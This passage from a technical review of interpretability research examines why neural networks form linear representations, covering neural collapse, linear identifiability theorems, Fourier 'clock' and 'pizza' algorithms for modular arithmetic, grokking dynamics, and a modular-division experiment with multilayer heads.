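One of their fixed heads was a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. When there are at least as many dimensions as classes, these rows form a simplex once their average is subtracted. Subtracting the average changes all the logits for an input equally, so the probabilities stay the same. This head therefore gives the encoder the arrangement that training favours anyway, and its success doesn't show how well an encoder could adapt to an awkward head, such as one whose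 113 rows lie around a circle.

In a simplex, all classes are also equally similar to each other. Suppose "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are four of the classes. Every pair of class means has the same dot product, so the difference between "king" and "queen" is perpendicular to the difference between "man" and "woman". Gender is linearly decodable, as is any grouping of the classes, but the direction from a male word to its female counterpart is different for each pair. Neural collapse can therefore explain linear decodability without explaining linear representation.

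### Concept directions from next-token prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why concepts might have fixed directions in language models, which have to predict words that the context only partly determines.

Jiang and colleagues assume that each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, with a different token for every combination. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The model's prediction is the softmax of the dot products f · g, where f is the last hidden state and g is a token's row of the output matrix W. They call a concept linear among the token vectors if changing that concept alone always shifts g in the same direction.

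For contexts that leave gender open, the model gives

log [p(king)/p(queen)] = (g(king) − g(queen)) · f.

Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in all such contexts and for all pairs of words that differ only in gender. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with every such hidden state f, so these two vectors can differ only along directions perpendicular to all of these hidden states. The condition on the odds holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language.

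A separate argument covers contexts that determine the gender. The correct odds are then infinite, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the differences between token vectors. Consider one context that determines only that the next word is male, and another that determines only that it is female. Hold their hidden states fixed at f₁ and f₀, and let Δ be the difference between the vectors of a male word and its female counterpart. The simplified loss for that pair of words is

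exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

On this kind of loss, gradient descent gradually turns Δ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, so the differences for all pairs of words end up parallel, whatever their initial values.

The theorem as stated requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, which is not quite enough. If f₁ = 2f₀, no Δ has a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other. The loss then has a finite minimum, and training never changes any part of Δ perpendicular to f₀, so the differences need not become parallel.

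A larger limitation is that real training changes the hidden states as well and involves far more than two contexts. Real vocabularies also lack a token for every combination of concepts, and yes-or-no concepts exclude cyclic ones such as the days of the week, whose circular arrangement may come from the statistics of text. Jiang and colleagues did find linear directions in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, where the condition on the odds need not hold. They also report that results from the language model LLaMA-2 confirm some of the theory's predictions.

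They conclude that linear structure does not depend on the choice of architecture. But both arguments assume that the log-odds are a dot product with the hidden state, so the conclusion covers different encoders but not different heads, and it applies only to the last hidden state.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

The same log-odds formula also shows how far a network's predictions determine its hidden states, without any assumptions about concepts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two networks with dot-product outputs and hidden states f and f′, both of width M. Suppose the networks give the same probabilities for every input. For any classes A and B, the log-odds must then agree:

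(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B)) · f′(x).

Choose M pairs of classes, and let the differences g(A) − g(B) be the columns of a matrix L and the corresponding differences g′(A) − g′(B) the columns of L′. This gives

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

If both matrices are invertible,

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix multiplying f(x) is the same for every input, so a single linear map turns the hidden states of one network into those of the other. Roeder and colleagues call this linear identifiability. The diversity condition requires that suitable pairs exist, which takes at least M + 1 classes. The argument fails at the first equation for a multilayer head, because the log-odds are no longer a dot product with the hidden state.

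When the theorem applies to two networks, any property that is linearly decodable from one is also linearly decodable from the other. For example, any two-dimensional network with the same output probabilities as the square must place its four classes at the corners of a parallelogram, where "signs agree" is again not linearly decodable. The tetrahedron does not contradict the theorem, because it gives the same top answers as the square but different probabilities for the wrong answers.

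Language models have enough tokens to meet the diversity condition, but a network that adds modulo 113 cannot meet it if its last hidden state has more than 112 dimensions. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal probabilities. Two networks can both give the right answer a probability of 0.9999 and divide the remaining 0.0001 very differently among the wrong answers. The theorem depends on the logarithms of those small probabilities, so two networks with nearly identical predictions on a task with one right answer can still have very different hidden states.

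Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this limit. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional hidden states, a linear map eventually aligned the hidden states of two separately trained networks almost perfectly. For networks trained to match image patches, linear similarity increased with more training, more data and larger models.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Hidden states from the last layer were more similar across the models than those from three earlier layers, as the theory suggests. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the theorem assumes models with the same width and the same predictions, and these four differ in both.

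### The "all or none" theorem

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) removed the diversity condition and the requirement of equal widths. They showed that two models give the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps take the parts of one model's hidden states and token vectors that affect the predictions to the corresponding parts in the other model. The rest of the hidden state can vary freely.

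A network's predictions don't determine whether a property is linearly decodable from its whole hidden state. For example, of the hidden states discussed earlier, a network with (a, b) can give the same probabilities as one with (a, b, ab) if the second network's head ignores the third coordinate. But "signs agree" is linearly decodable only from (a, b, ab).

A model's predictions can determine whether a linear property holds if the property concerns only the relevant part of the hidden state. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose the relevant part of the hidden state after the question is a linear function, plus a constant, of the hidden state after the text alone. A linear probe on the earlier hidden state can then reproduce the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the function also depends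 only on the relevant part of the earlier state, the theorem shows that the linear relation holds in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

The theorem doesn't show which of the two is true, and Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear relations arise. The theorem also assumes that the two models make exactly the same predictions and share a vocabulary. Two models that fit the true distribution perfectly would meet the first assumption, but softmax models can't do this, because softmax gives every text a positive probability and some texts never occur.

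Vector differences such as "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest" need to be parallel only in the part of the token vectors that affects predictions. Yet researchers see parallel differences when they plot the directions in which whole vectors vary most, where large irrelevant components would hide them. Marconato and colleagues infer that these components are small in practice. Either the models satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm favors small irrelevant components among models with equal predictions. Weight decay could contribute, since it shrinks any component of W that does not lower the loss.

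### Which representations count as the same

Replacing the features h with Ah and the head's weights W with WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every logit unchanged. The features remain linearly decodable, but they generally lose the equal angles of neural collapse. The predictions alone therefore don't determine the angles, so an additional preference such as weight decay has to.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that every claim about linear representations should specify which changes of this kind count as mere redescription. A group action is the mathematical way to do so. They distinguish three nested groups of changes:

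- Affine changes apply any invertible matrix and add a constant vector. They preserve the dimension of a subspace and the existence of an affine probe for a property.
- Similarities allow only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. They also preserve angles and cosines.
- Isometries exclude rescaling as well, so they preserve distances and lengths.

On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. One may be about a displacement that changes a concept, and another about a probe that detects it. These two vectors change differently when the coordinates change. Suppose both are (1, 1), and we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by ten. The displacement becomes (10, 1), but the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20, although the original and rescaled networks can still give identical predictions.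 Comparing probes with displacements by cosine therefore assumes a particular geometry.

The architecture can rule out some claims about geometry. Attention compares positions through dot products between query and key vectors. In its basic form, a matching change to the queries can cancel any invertible linear change to the keys, so the cosine between two keys can change while the network still computes the same function. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they don't rule out claims about angles there.

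The measure used in the GPT-2 comparison has a related problem. It keeps only the directions with the largest variance before finding the best linear match, and Yao and colleagues point out that a general invertible map can change which directions are kept. Two exactly linearly equivalent models might therefore appear less similar than they are.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are real facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that a more general claim needs evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs. The measurements of neural collapse provide some of that evidence, because the same angles appeared across 21 combinations of architecture and data.

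### How the encoder and head develop during training

The theorems describe idealised solutions or the end of training. Chou and colleagues instead tracked the encoder and the linear head separately throughout training. They focused on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve held-out ones.

Their tasks were addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, which asks for the parity of three fixed coordinates out of 40. They trained MLPs and, where applicable, transformers, and used four kinds of measurement:

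- The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain linearly separable in at least half of all random projections. A lower value means more robust separation.
- Geometric measures describe the size and dimension of each class's cloud of hidden states, and how the centres and axes of different clouds align.
- A linear probe, trained on the same examples as the network, shows how much better another linear head could do with the same hidden states.
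- Kernel alignment measures how well the similarities between hidden states match the labels, and so how readily gradient steps on the head can fit them.

Kumar and colleagues had earlier described grokking as a switch from a "lazy" phase, in which the features barely change, to a "rich" one, in which they reorganise. Chou and colleagues found evidence against a strict reading of this account, on which the critical dimension should stay flat until held-out accuracy starts to rise. About 20 to 80 per cent of the dimension's total fall on training inputs came before that point, as did 5 to 50 per cent of its fall on held-out inputs. Where the figure is 5 per cent, though, almost all of the fall on held-out inputs still came after accuracy started to rise.

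Before the jump, kernel alignment was higher on training inputs than on held-out ones. The difference was typically largest after the network had fitted all its training examples but before it began to generalise. It was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking. The linear head can thus separate the training examples long before the encoder produces features that separate new ones.

The measurements also cast doubt on an earlier example of grokking with handwritten digits. That experiment used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images and multiplied the initial weights by more than four. Probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased before held-out accuracy rose, so the features got worse during that period. Neither the delay in held-out accuracy nor the decline in the features occurred under standard training.

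In another experiment, some training labels were deliberately wrong, and held-out accuracy fell before recovering. Linear probes for the correct labels were more accurate than the network's own head on both training and held-out inputs. So the hidden states contained linearly decodable information about the correct labels that the head was not using well.

On all three grokking tasks, the class clouds became smaller and lower-dimensional in both MLPs and transformers, which is consistent with movement towards neural collapse. But the two architectures arranged their features differently, even with the same task and the same kind of head. In MLPs, the centres of the clouds became more aligned and their axes less aligned, while the reverse happened in transformers.

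## Fourier features in networks trained on modular arithmetic

Some small networks add modulo p by placing numbers on circles and computing the answer from an angle. Researchers have reconstructed this method almost weight by weight, showing which parts of the circular arrangement a linear head needs and which parts come from training.

### Addition as rotation

Suppose p = 97 and the numbers 0 to 96 are spaced evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles. For example, 50 + 60 = 110, which is 13 steps past a full turn, so the answer is 13.

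Consecutive numbers can also sit k steps apart on the circle instead of one. The whole number k is the frequency, and the number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. Because 97 is prime, every k from 1 to 96 gives each number its own position. Frequencies k and 97 − k produce mirror images of the same circle, so there are 48 different circles.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. The input embeddings represent a as (cos ωa, sin ωa) and b as (cos ωb, sin ωb).
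2. The middle layers combine them using the identities cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb and sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.
3. The head gives each possible answer c the logit cos ωc cos ω(a + b) + sin ωc sin ω(a + b), which equals cos ω(a + b − c).

The last step is linear in the hidden state (cos ω(a + b), sin ω(a + b)), and the output head's row for c is (cos ωc, sin ωc). The logit for c is the dot product of these two vectors, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

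The second step multiplies features of a by features of b, and a linear head requires this step. Across all pairs with the answer 7, a and b each take all 97 values once, so the average embedding of a is the average over all numbers, and the same is true for b. Pairs with the answer 8 have the same averages. A flat boundary separating the two groups would put their averages on opposite sides, which is impossible because the averages are equal. The same argument applies to any two answers, so no two are linearly separable when the hidden state is just the two embeddings, added or concatenated. This holds for any embeddings, whether or not they form circles.

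### How several frequencies widen the gap

With k = 1, the answers lie around a circle, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, and the correct answer scores only 1 − cos(2π/97), or about 0.0021, higher than its two neighbours. Another frequency gives the same smallest gap, but with different wrong answers closest to the correct one in score. With k = 10, for example, these are the numbers 29 away from the correct answer, because 10 × 29 is one less than 3 × 97.

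Adding the logits from both circles helps because a close rival on one circle is usually further away on the other. The answer's neighbours on the first circle are ten steps away on the second, where their logits are 0.203 lower than the answer's. The numbers 29 away from the answer are its neighbours on the second circle, but their logits on the first are 1.30 lower. With both circles, the smallest gap between the answer and any rival is 0.205, nearly a hundred times larger than before.

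The table extends the calculation to more frequencies, all with equal weight. The set of five comes from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), which found that these were the strongest frequencies in the input embeddings of a small MLP trained on addition modulo 97.

| Frequencies | Smallest gap | Gap per frequency | Closest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 1 away |
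| 1, 10 | 0.205 | 0.10 | 1 away |
| 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 32 away |
| All 48 | 48.5 | 1.01 | all equally close |

Comparing the gap per frequency is fairer, because each extra circle also lengthens the hidden state. To reach a gap of 10, a head must multiply its logits by about 4,800 with one frequency and by about 7 with these five.

The last row is the simplex of neural collapse. The 48 cosines for any wrong answer add up to −1/2, so the hidden states of any two different answers have a cosine similarity of −1/96. One-hot vectors of the answer (a 1 in the answer's position and 0 elsewhere) form the same simplex, apart from a shift, a rotation and a change of scale. Finding Fourier features of the answer in the last hidden state is therefore informative only if the network uses a few frequencies, or if individual neurons specialise in one frequency.

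### Tests on a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and it gave its answer at the equals sign. It had hidden states of width 128, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. The network quickly memorised its training set, which contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, but solved held-out pairs only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

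The network's input embeddings had six strong frequencies, and later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The combined matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits was almost entirely confined to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent of its norm outside them. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of ω(a + b) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations.

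These ten readings are approximately fixed combinations of the logits, so a linear probe can also recover them from the last hidden state. They nearly meet Saurez and colleagues' definition of a communicable feature.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions. Removing them from the MLP activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not.

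For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

The same interventions show when the features formed. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, performance on held-out pairs barely changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. Held-out performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues describe a related account in which weight decay favours the general solution because it is more efficient. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

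### Division on a reordered circle

Division needs a different order around the circle. For a prime p, some number g, called a generator, has powers that run through every number from 1 to p − 1. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power of g that produces it. Modulo 7, the number 3 is a generator:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

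Dividing two numbers modulo 7 means subtracting their exponents, as powers of 3, modulo 6. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ modulo 7, so 2 divided by 6 has exponent 2 − 3 = −1, which is 5 modulo 6. The fifth power of 3 is 5 modulo 7, and 6 × 5 = 30, which is 2 modulo 7. Ordered by exponent, the numbers lie on a circle as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and dividing by one of them rotates the circle. Zero is not a power of 3, so a network has to treat it separately.

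Modulo 97, this circle has 96 places, and a single frequency still leaves a gap of only 0.0021. Because 96 is not prime, some frequencies also put several numbers in the same place. The same happens modulo 7, where the circle has six places. Frequency 2 puts 1 with 6, 3 with 4, and 2 with 5, while frequency 3 uses only two places, one for 1, 2 and 4 and the other for 3, 5 and 6. Choosing another generator only relabels the frequencies.

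This order matters for interpreting experiments on multiplication, which adds exponents. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. Subtraction, like addition, led to sparse input embeddings. Multiplication used all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines, both in the embeddings and in the map from neurons to logits.

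A network may still use circles for multiplication despite that result. Furuta and colleagues measured frequencies over the numbers in their ordinary order, and a single circle in logarithm order has exactly equal strength at all 48 ordinary frequencies (a consequence of a classical result on Gauss sums). The cosines could come from the number 0, because a coordinate that singles out 0 is an equal mixture of cosines at every frequency. A spectrum computed in logarithm order would show whether the network uses a few circles.

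### Are Fourier features required?

A network can add modulo p without favouring any frequency. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct one with a single hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. It has two neurons for each pair of numbers. Let x be 1 if the first input is the pair's first number and 0 otherwise, and define y in the same way for the second. The two neurons together compute

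(x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy,

which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The network adds this to the right answer's logit. Modulo 97 it needs 18,818 neurons.

This network's logits are a one-hot vector of the answer, so a linear probe for cos ω(a + b) would succeed at every frequency, even though the network does not compute with Fourier features.

Morwani and colleagues explain why training avoids such solutions. They define the margin as the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. Among networks with the same overall weight size, those with a larger margin are more efficient. As the penalty on weights becomes very small, the networks that minimise penalised cross-entropy approach the largest margin possible for a given weight size.

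The theorem for addition covers networks with one hidden layer, the activation x², no biases and one-hot inputs. The network must have at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 384 for p = 97, and the training set must include every pair. The penalty is the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. At the largest margin, each neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output are all cosine waves of the same frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

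Each neuron has one frequency because its contribution to the average margin is proportional to

Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where the three factors measure how much of frequency j is in its weights for a, for b and for the output. The constraint limits the sum of their squares. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies, every factor shrinks by √2 and every product by 2√2. Two such products add up to only 71 per cent of what the neuron would contribute with a single frequency.

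In experiments modulo 71, networks of this kind approached the predicted margin, and almost all the power in each neuron's embedding was at one frequency. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty, but the share in their neurons was still about 90 per cent. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* describes a different training algorithm that also produced sinusoidal weights in a network with squaring neurons, so the pattern does not depend on standard gradient descent.

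Margin maximisation explains why neurons specialise, but not why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, since the network with the largest margin uses them all. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) reports the same contrast modulo 29, where an MLP with squaring neurons used all 14 frequencies and a transformer used two.

### How common are sparse spectra?

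Manir and Rupa compared three networks trained on 20 per cent of the input pairs modulo 97. In a transformer, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the power in the input embeddings. They held 75.6 per cent in an MLP with ReLU neurons and 74.7 per cent in an MLP that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In random embeddings, any five frequencies would hold about 10 per cent.

Manir and Rupa call sparse Fourier representations a universal property of networks that have grokked modular addition, but they analysed only one training run of each kind. They also take the two frequencies that the MLPs share, 6 and 21, as a sign of a common solution, but two sets of five frequencies chosen at random from 48 would share at least two about 8 per cent of the time. No frequency is special to the task either, because multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant turns any frequency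 into any other.

Results varied more in a larger set of runs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers on arithmetic modulo 59. Among one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34 per cent had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent did. Some of the transformers without circular embeddings arranged numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

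These percentages probably understate how often networks use Fourier features. The test for a circular embedding requires the four directions of largest variance to be waves with an average purity of at least 99.5 per cent. If two circles have the same size, those directions can be arbitrary mixtures of both, so even an embedding made entirely of Fourier features can fail the test. But Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study, so it is unclear how many of those networks use a different algorithm.

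### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the clock. It requires multiplying features of a by features of b, which attention can do. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give every position the same weight. The second network still learned to add, but its logits followed a different formula, which they call the pizza.

The pizza starts by averaging the two embeddings. The average of two points on a circle is

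cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

This vector has half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front can be negative, so pairs with the same answer lie on a line through the centre instead of at one point. The MLP can recover the full angle from absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit for c is then approximately

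|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c).

The first factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with k = 1, numbers 29 apart have a factor of only 0.027. The network needs other frequencies to compensate. The fixed-attention network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three, while the ordinary transformer needed only three for perfect accuracy.

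For single circles of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75 per cent. The best clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variance even for an ideal pizza, so the 75 per cent doesn't mean that the network was partly a clock. Nanda and colleagues obtained 95 per cent with cosines of this form, which is well above that limit, so their network was not a pure pizza.

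Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

The difference has little effect on how a linear head reads the answer. In both algorithms, the head's row for c is (cos ωc, sin ωc), and the hidden state points towards the row for the right answer. In the pizza algorithm, the hidden state's length also varies with a − b, as in the earlier example h = am, where the sign was linearly decodable but the size of the reading changed.

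### One algorithm or several?

Two later papers with overlapping authors argue that clocks and pizzas are not separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A single frequency gives an approximate remainder. Modulo 59, frequency 15 puts numbers that are 4 apart next to each other on the circle, so it barely distinguishes the answer from numbers 4 away, and the network needs other frequencies to tell them apart. The same pattern appeared in a clock network and a pizza network.

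But any network that adds up logits from several circles divides the work this way, so the comparison with remainders doesn't show whether the networks compute cos ω(a + b) by the same steps.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined those steps by measuring what enters the first layer of MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity. They model a neuron's input as

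cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′).

If φ and φ′ are equal for each neuron, all neurons of one frequency depend on two numbers, cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average, and their possible values fill a disc. If φ and φ′ are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, whose possible values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would instead place the input pairs (a, b) on a circle at this stage, with the multiplication already done.

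The clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues trained both formed discs, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance for the frequencies that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the inputs that most strongly activated each neuron had almost the same distribution with ordinary and fixed attention, although the small difference was statistically significant. An MLP that received the embeddings side by side formed a torus rather than a disc.

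These results are strong evidence that attention does not do the multiplication in the networks studied. If a hidden state is only the sum of a feature of a and a feature of b, no two answers are linearly separable in it, so the MLP has to make them separable. Nanda and colleagues' quadratic formulas are compatible with this because the formulas describe neurons after the ReLU, which can create products from a sum.

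The evidence that the networks are otherwise the same is weaker. Zhong and colleagues had compared how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network, so networks can share a disc in the first layer without the whole computation being identical.

In deeper networks, the side-by-side MLP's representations changed across layers from a torus to a circle, while those of the other architectures changed from a disc towards a circle. The representations differed most in the first layer and became more alike towards the logits, where a linear head needs the answers to be separable.

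### Embeddings without Fourier features

Fourier features in the input embeddings do not guarantee Fourier features just before the output head, or vice versa. For example, the sixth frequency in the embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network played no significant part in later layers.

The embeddings don't need Fourier features for later layers to learn them. Lin's MLP received one-hot inputs, which amount to a fixed embedding with no preferred frequency. It still grokked, and its hidden layer learned waves at all 14 frequencies.

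Grokking with frozen random embeddings would not be evidence against the Fourier algorithm, because the first trainable layer could still create the circles. If the embeddings are 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions, they are almost certainly linearly independent, so that layer's matrix can map them to any 97 points, including points on a circle.

Frozen embeddings from another task can hinder learning. Furuta and colleagues trained a transformer on one operation, froze its embeddings and trained the rest of a new network on a second operation. Embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa. Embeddings from addition hindered learning of multiplication, and vice versa, and some combinations of operations still failed to help when the training set contained 90 per cent of the pairs. One possible reason is that embeddings with only a few frequencies span only a few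 dimensions. Five circles with the numbers in their usual order span ten dimensions, and no linear map can turn them into a circle ordered by discrete logarithm, whereas a linear map can turn linearly independent random vectors into any arrangement.

Lin also followed both kinds of feature during training using the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs' outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In the MLP, the kernel's strongest components already matched waves in a and in b separately before training. The kernel's match with waves in a + b started small and grew fastest around the onset of grokking.

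Manir and Rupa's spectra cover only the input embeddings, so they cannot show which features the output head receives. A linear head needs an earlier layer to combine a and b, but a multilayer head could combine them itself, so the layer before it might contain only separate features of a and b.

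## What a multilayer head permits: the modular division experiment

A linear head can only pick out answers that are already linearly separable in the hidden state beneath it. A wide enough multilayer head can separate the answers itself, as long as inputs with different answers have different hidden states. Saurez and colleagues gave a small transformer a multilayer head to see whether the hidden state would lose its linear structure, and a linear probe failed in some runs.

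### Bending the hidden state

Let φ be a network's encoder, H its head, and T any invertible map on the space of hidden states. A second network with the encoder T(φ(x)) and the head H(T⁻¹(h)) gives the same output for every input, because its head undoes T. If both heads are linear, the results on linear identifiability imply that the relevant parts of the two hidden states are linear images of each other. With a multilayer head, T can relate them nonlinearly.

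Suppose the hidden state is (x, y), where x is −1, 0 or 1 and y is −1 or 1, and the network should answer "yes" when y = 1. A linear probe reads the answer from y. Now let T add 4|x| to the second coordinate. The "yes" points move to (−1, 5), (0, 1) and (1, 5), and the "no" points to (−1, 3), (0, −1) and (1, 3). The point (0, 3) lies halfway between two "no" points and also inside the triangle of "yes" points, so no straight line separates the two groups. The best linear probe gets five of the six cases right. A two-layer head can still get all six right, because it can compute |x| with ReLU neurons and subtract 4|x| from the second coordinate.

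A linear probe can sometimes still read the answer itself after a warp. If all inputs with the same answer share one hidden state, a linear head with a bias can tell the answers apart wherever T puts them, by giving the highest score to the answer whose point is nearest. The probe in the example fails because x spreads each answer over three points. With one hidden state per answer, a warp can still make a linear probe fail on a property that groups several answers, such as whether the answer is even.

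The width of the head limits how complicated a warp it can undo. Suppose the hidden state is a single integer from 0 to 96 and a two-layer head must classify it as odd or even. The difference between the odd and even scores must change sign 96 times. With m ReLU neurons, the graph of this difference has at most m + 1 straight pieces, each of which crosses zero at most once, so the head needs at least 95 neurons. If the encoder supplied the parity as a separate coordinate, the head would need no hidden neurons.

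There is also no obvious reason for training to produce a warp. Bending the space and then straightening it takes extra weights in both the encoder and the head and doesn't improve predictions, so weight decay should discourage it. The argument shows only that the outputs don't determine whether a probe succeeds, not that probes will often fail.

A multilayer head still requires linear separability, but at a later point in the network. Its final matrix is linear, so the right answer must get the highest score from the activations just before that matrix. A linear probe on those activations can do as well as the network, even if a probe at h fails.

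### Leaving part of the computation to the head

A more plausible reason for a probe to fail is that the encoder leaves the last part of the task to the head. Exclusive-or is the smallest example. It is 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden state is just (a, b), a two-layer head can compute it as

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

The result is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1). A linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right, as in the earlier example of agreeing signs.

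A similar head can add modulo 97. Let the encoder output the ordinary sum s = a + b, a number from 0 to 192. The head then computes

c = ReLU(s) − 97 ReLU(s − 96) + 97 ReLU(s − 97).

Up to s = 96, only the first term is above zero. From 97 onwards, the other two terms together subtract 97. For 50 + 60, the head computes 110 − 97 × 14 + 97 × 13 = 13, which is correct. Replacing 97 with 2 and 96 with 1 gives the exclusive-or head, since the last term is then always zero. The final matrix and its biases can turn c into 97 logits as described for answers on a line, giving answer j the logit 2jc − j².

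This network has no circles and never multiplies a feature of a by a feature of b. Three neurons in the head do the wrapping. A linear probe on s could be right for at most 7,057 of the 9,409 pairs, or 75 per cent. Every answer except 96 occurs at two values of s, such as 13 and 110, but a linear probe can give each answer only one unbroken interval of s, so it can do no better than choose the more common value for each answer.

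Division works the same way if the embeddings place each nonzero number at its discrete logarithm, because the encoder then only has to subtract. Training may never find these solutions, which need biases as low as −9,216. But their existence proves that modular arithmetic with a multilayer head requires neither Fourier features nor a linearly decodable answer at h.

### The division experiment

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with a multilayer head in place of the usual unembedding matrix. They trained a linear probe alongside it on the same hidden states. They detached the probe, blocking its gradient from reaching the rest of the network, so it could not push the encoder towards a more linear arrangement.

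The multilayer head reached about 95 per cent accuracy on validation pairs, compared with about 20 per cent for the linear probe and about 1 per cent for guessing. Saurez and colleagues also looked for Fourier structure in the embeddings and found none. In a principal component analysis (PCA), which plots points along the directions in which they vary most, the numbers were scattered instead of forming a circle.

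Some runs with different random seeds, which change such things as the initial weights, did develop Fourier structure. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

Saurez and colleagues conclude that nonlinear heads permit Fourier representations but don't require them, and that linear interfaces "constrain representations to be directional". They meant the experiment to support their theorem about linear interfaces over Jiang and colleagues' explanation, which is based on training.

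### How much the experiment supports

The gap between 95 and 20 per cent is the most solid part of the result. A linear head that scored 95 per cent on those hidden states would be a linear probe with 95 per cent accuracy. So unless the probe was poorly trained, the multilayer head was using information in a form that no linear head could have used equally well. The other runs show that a multilayer head doesn't always produce such a gap.

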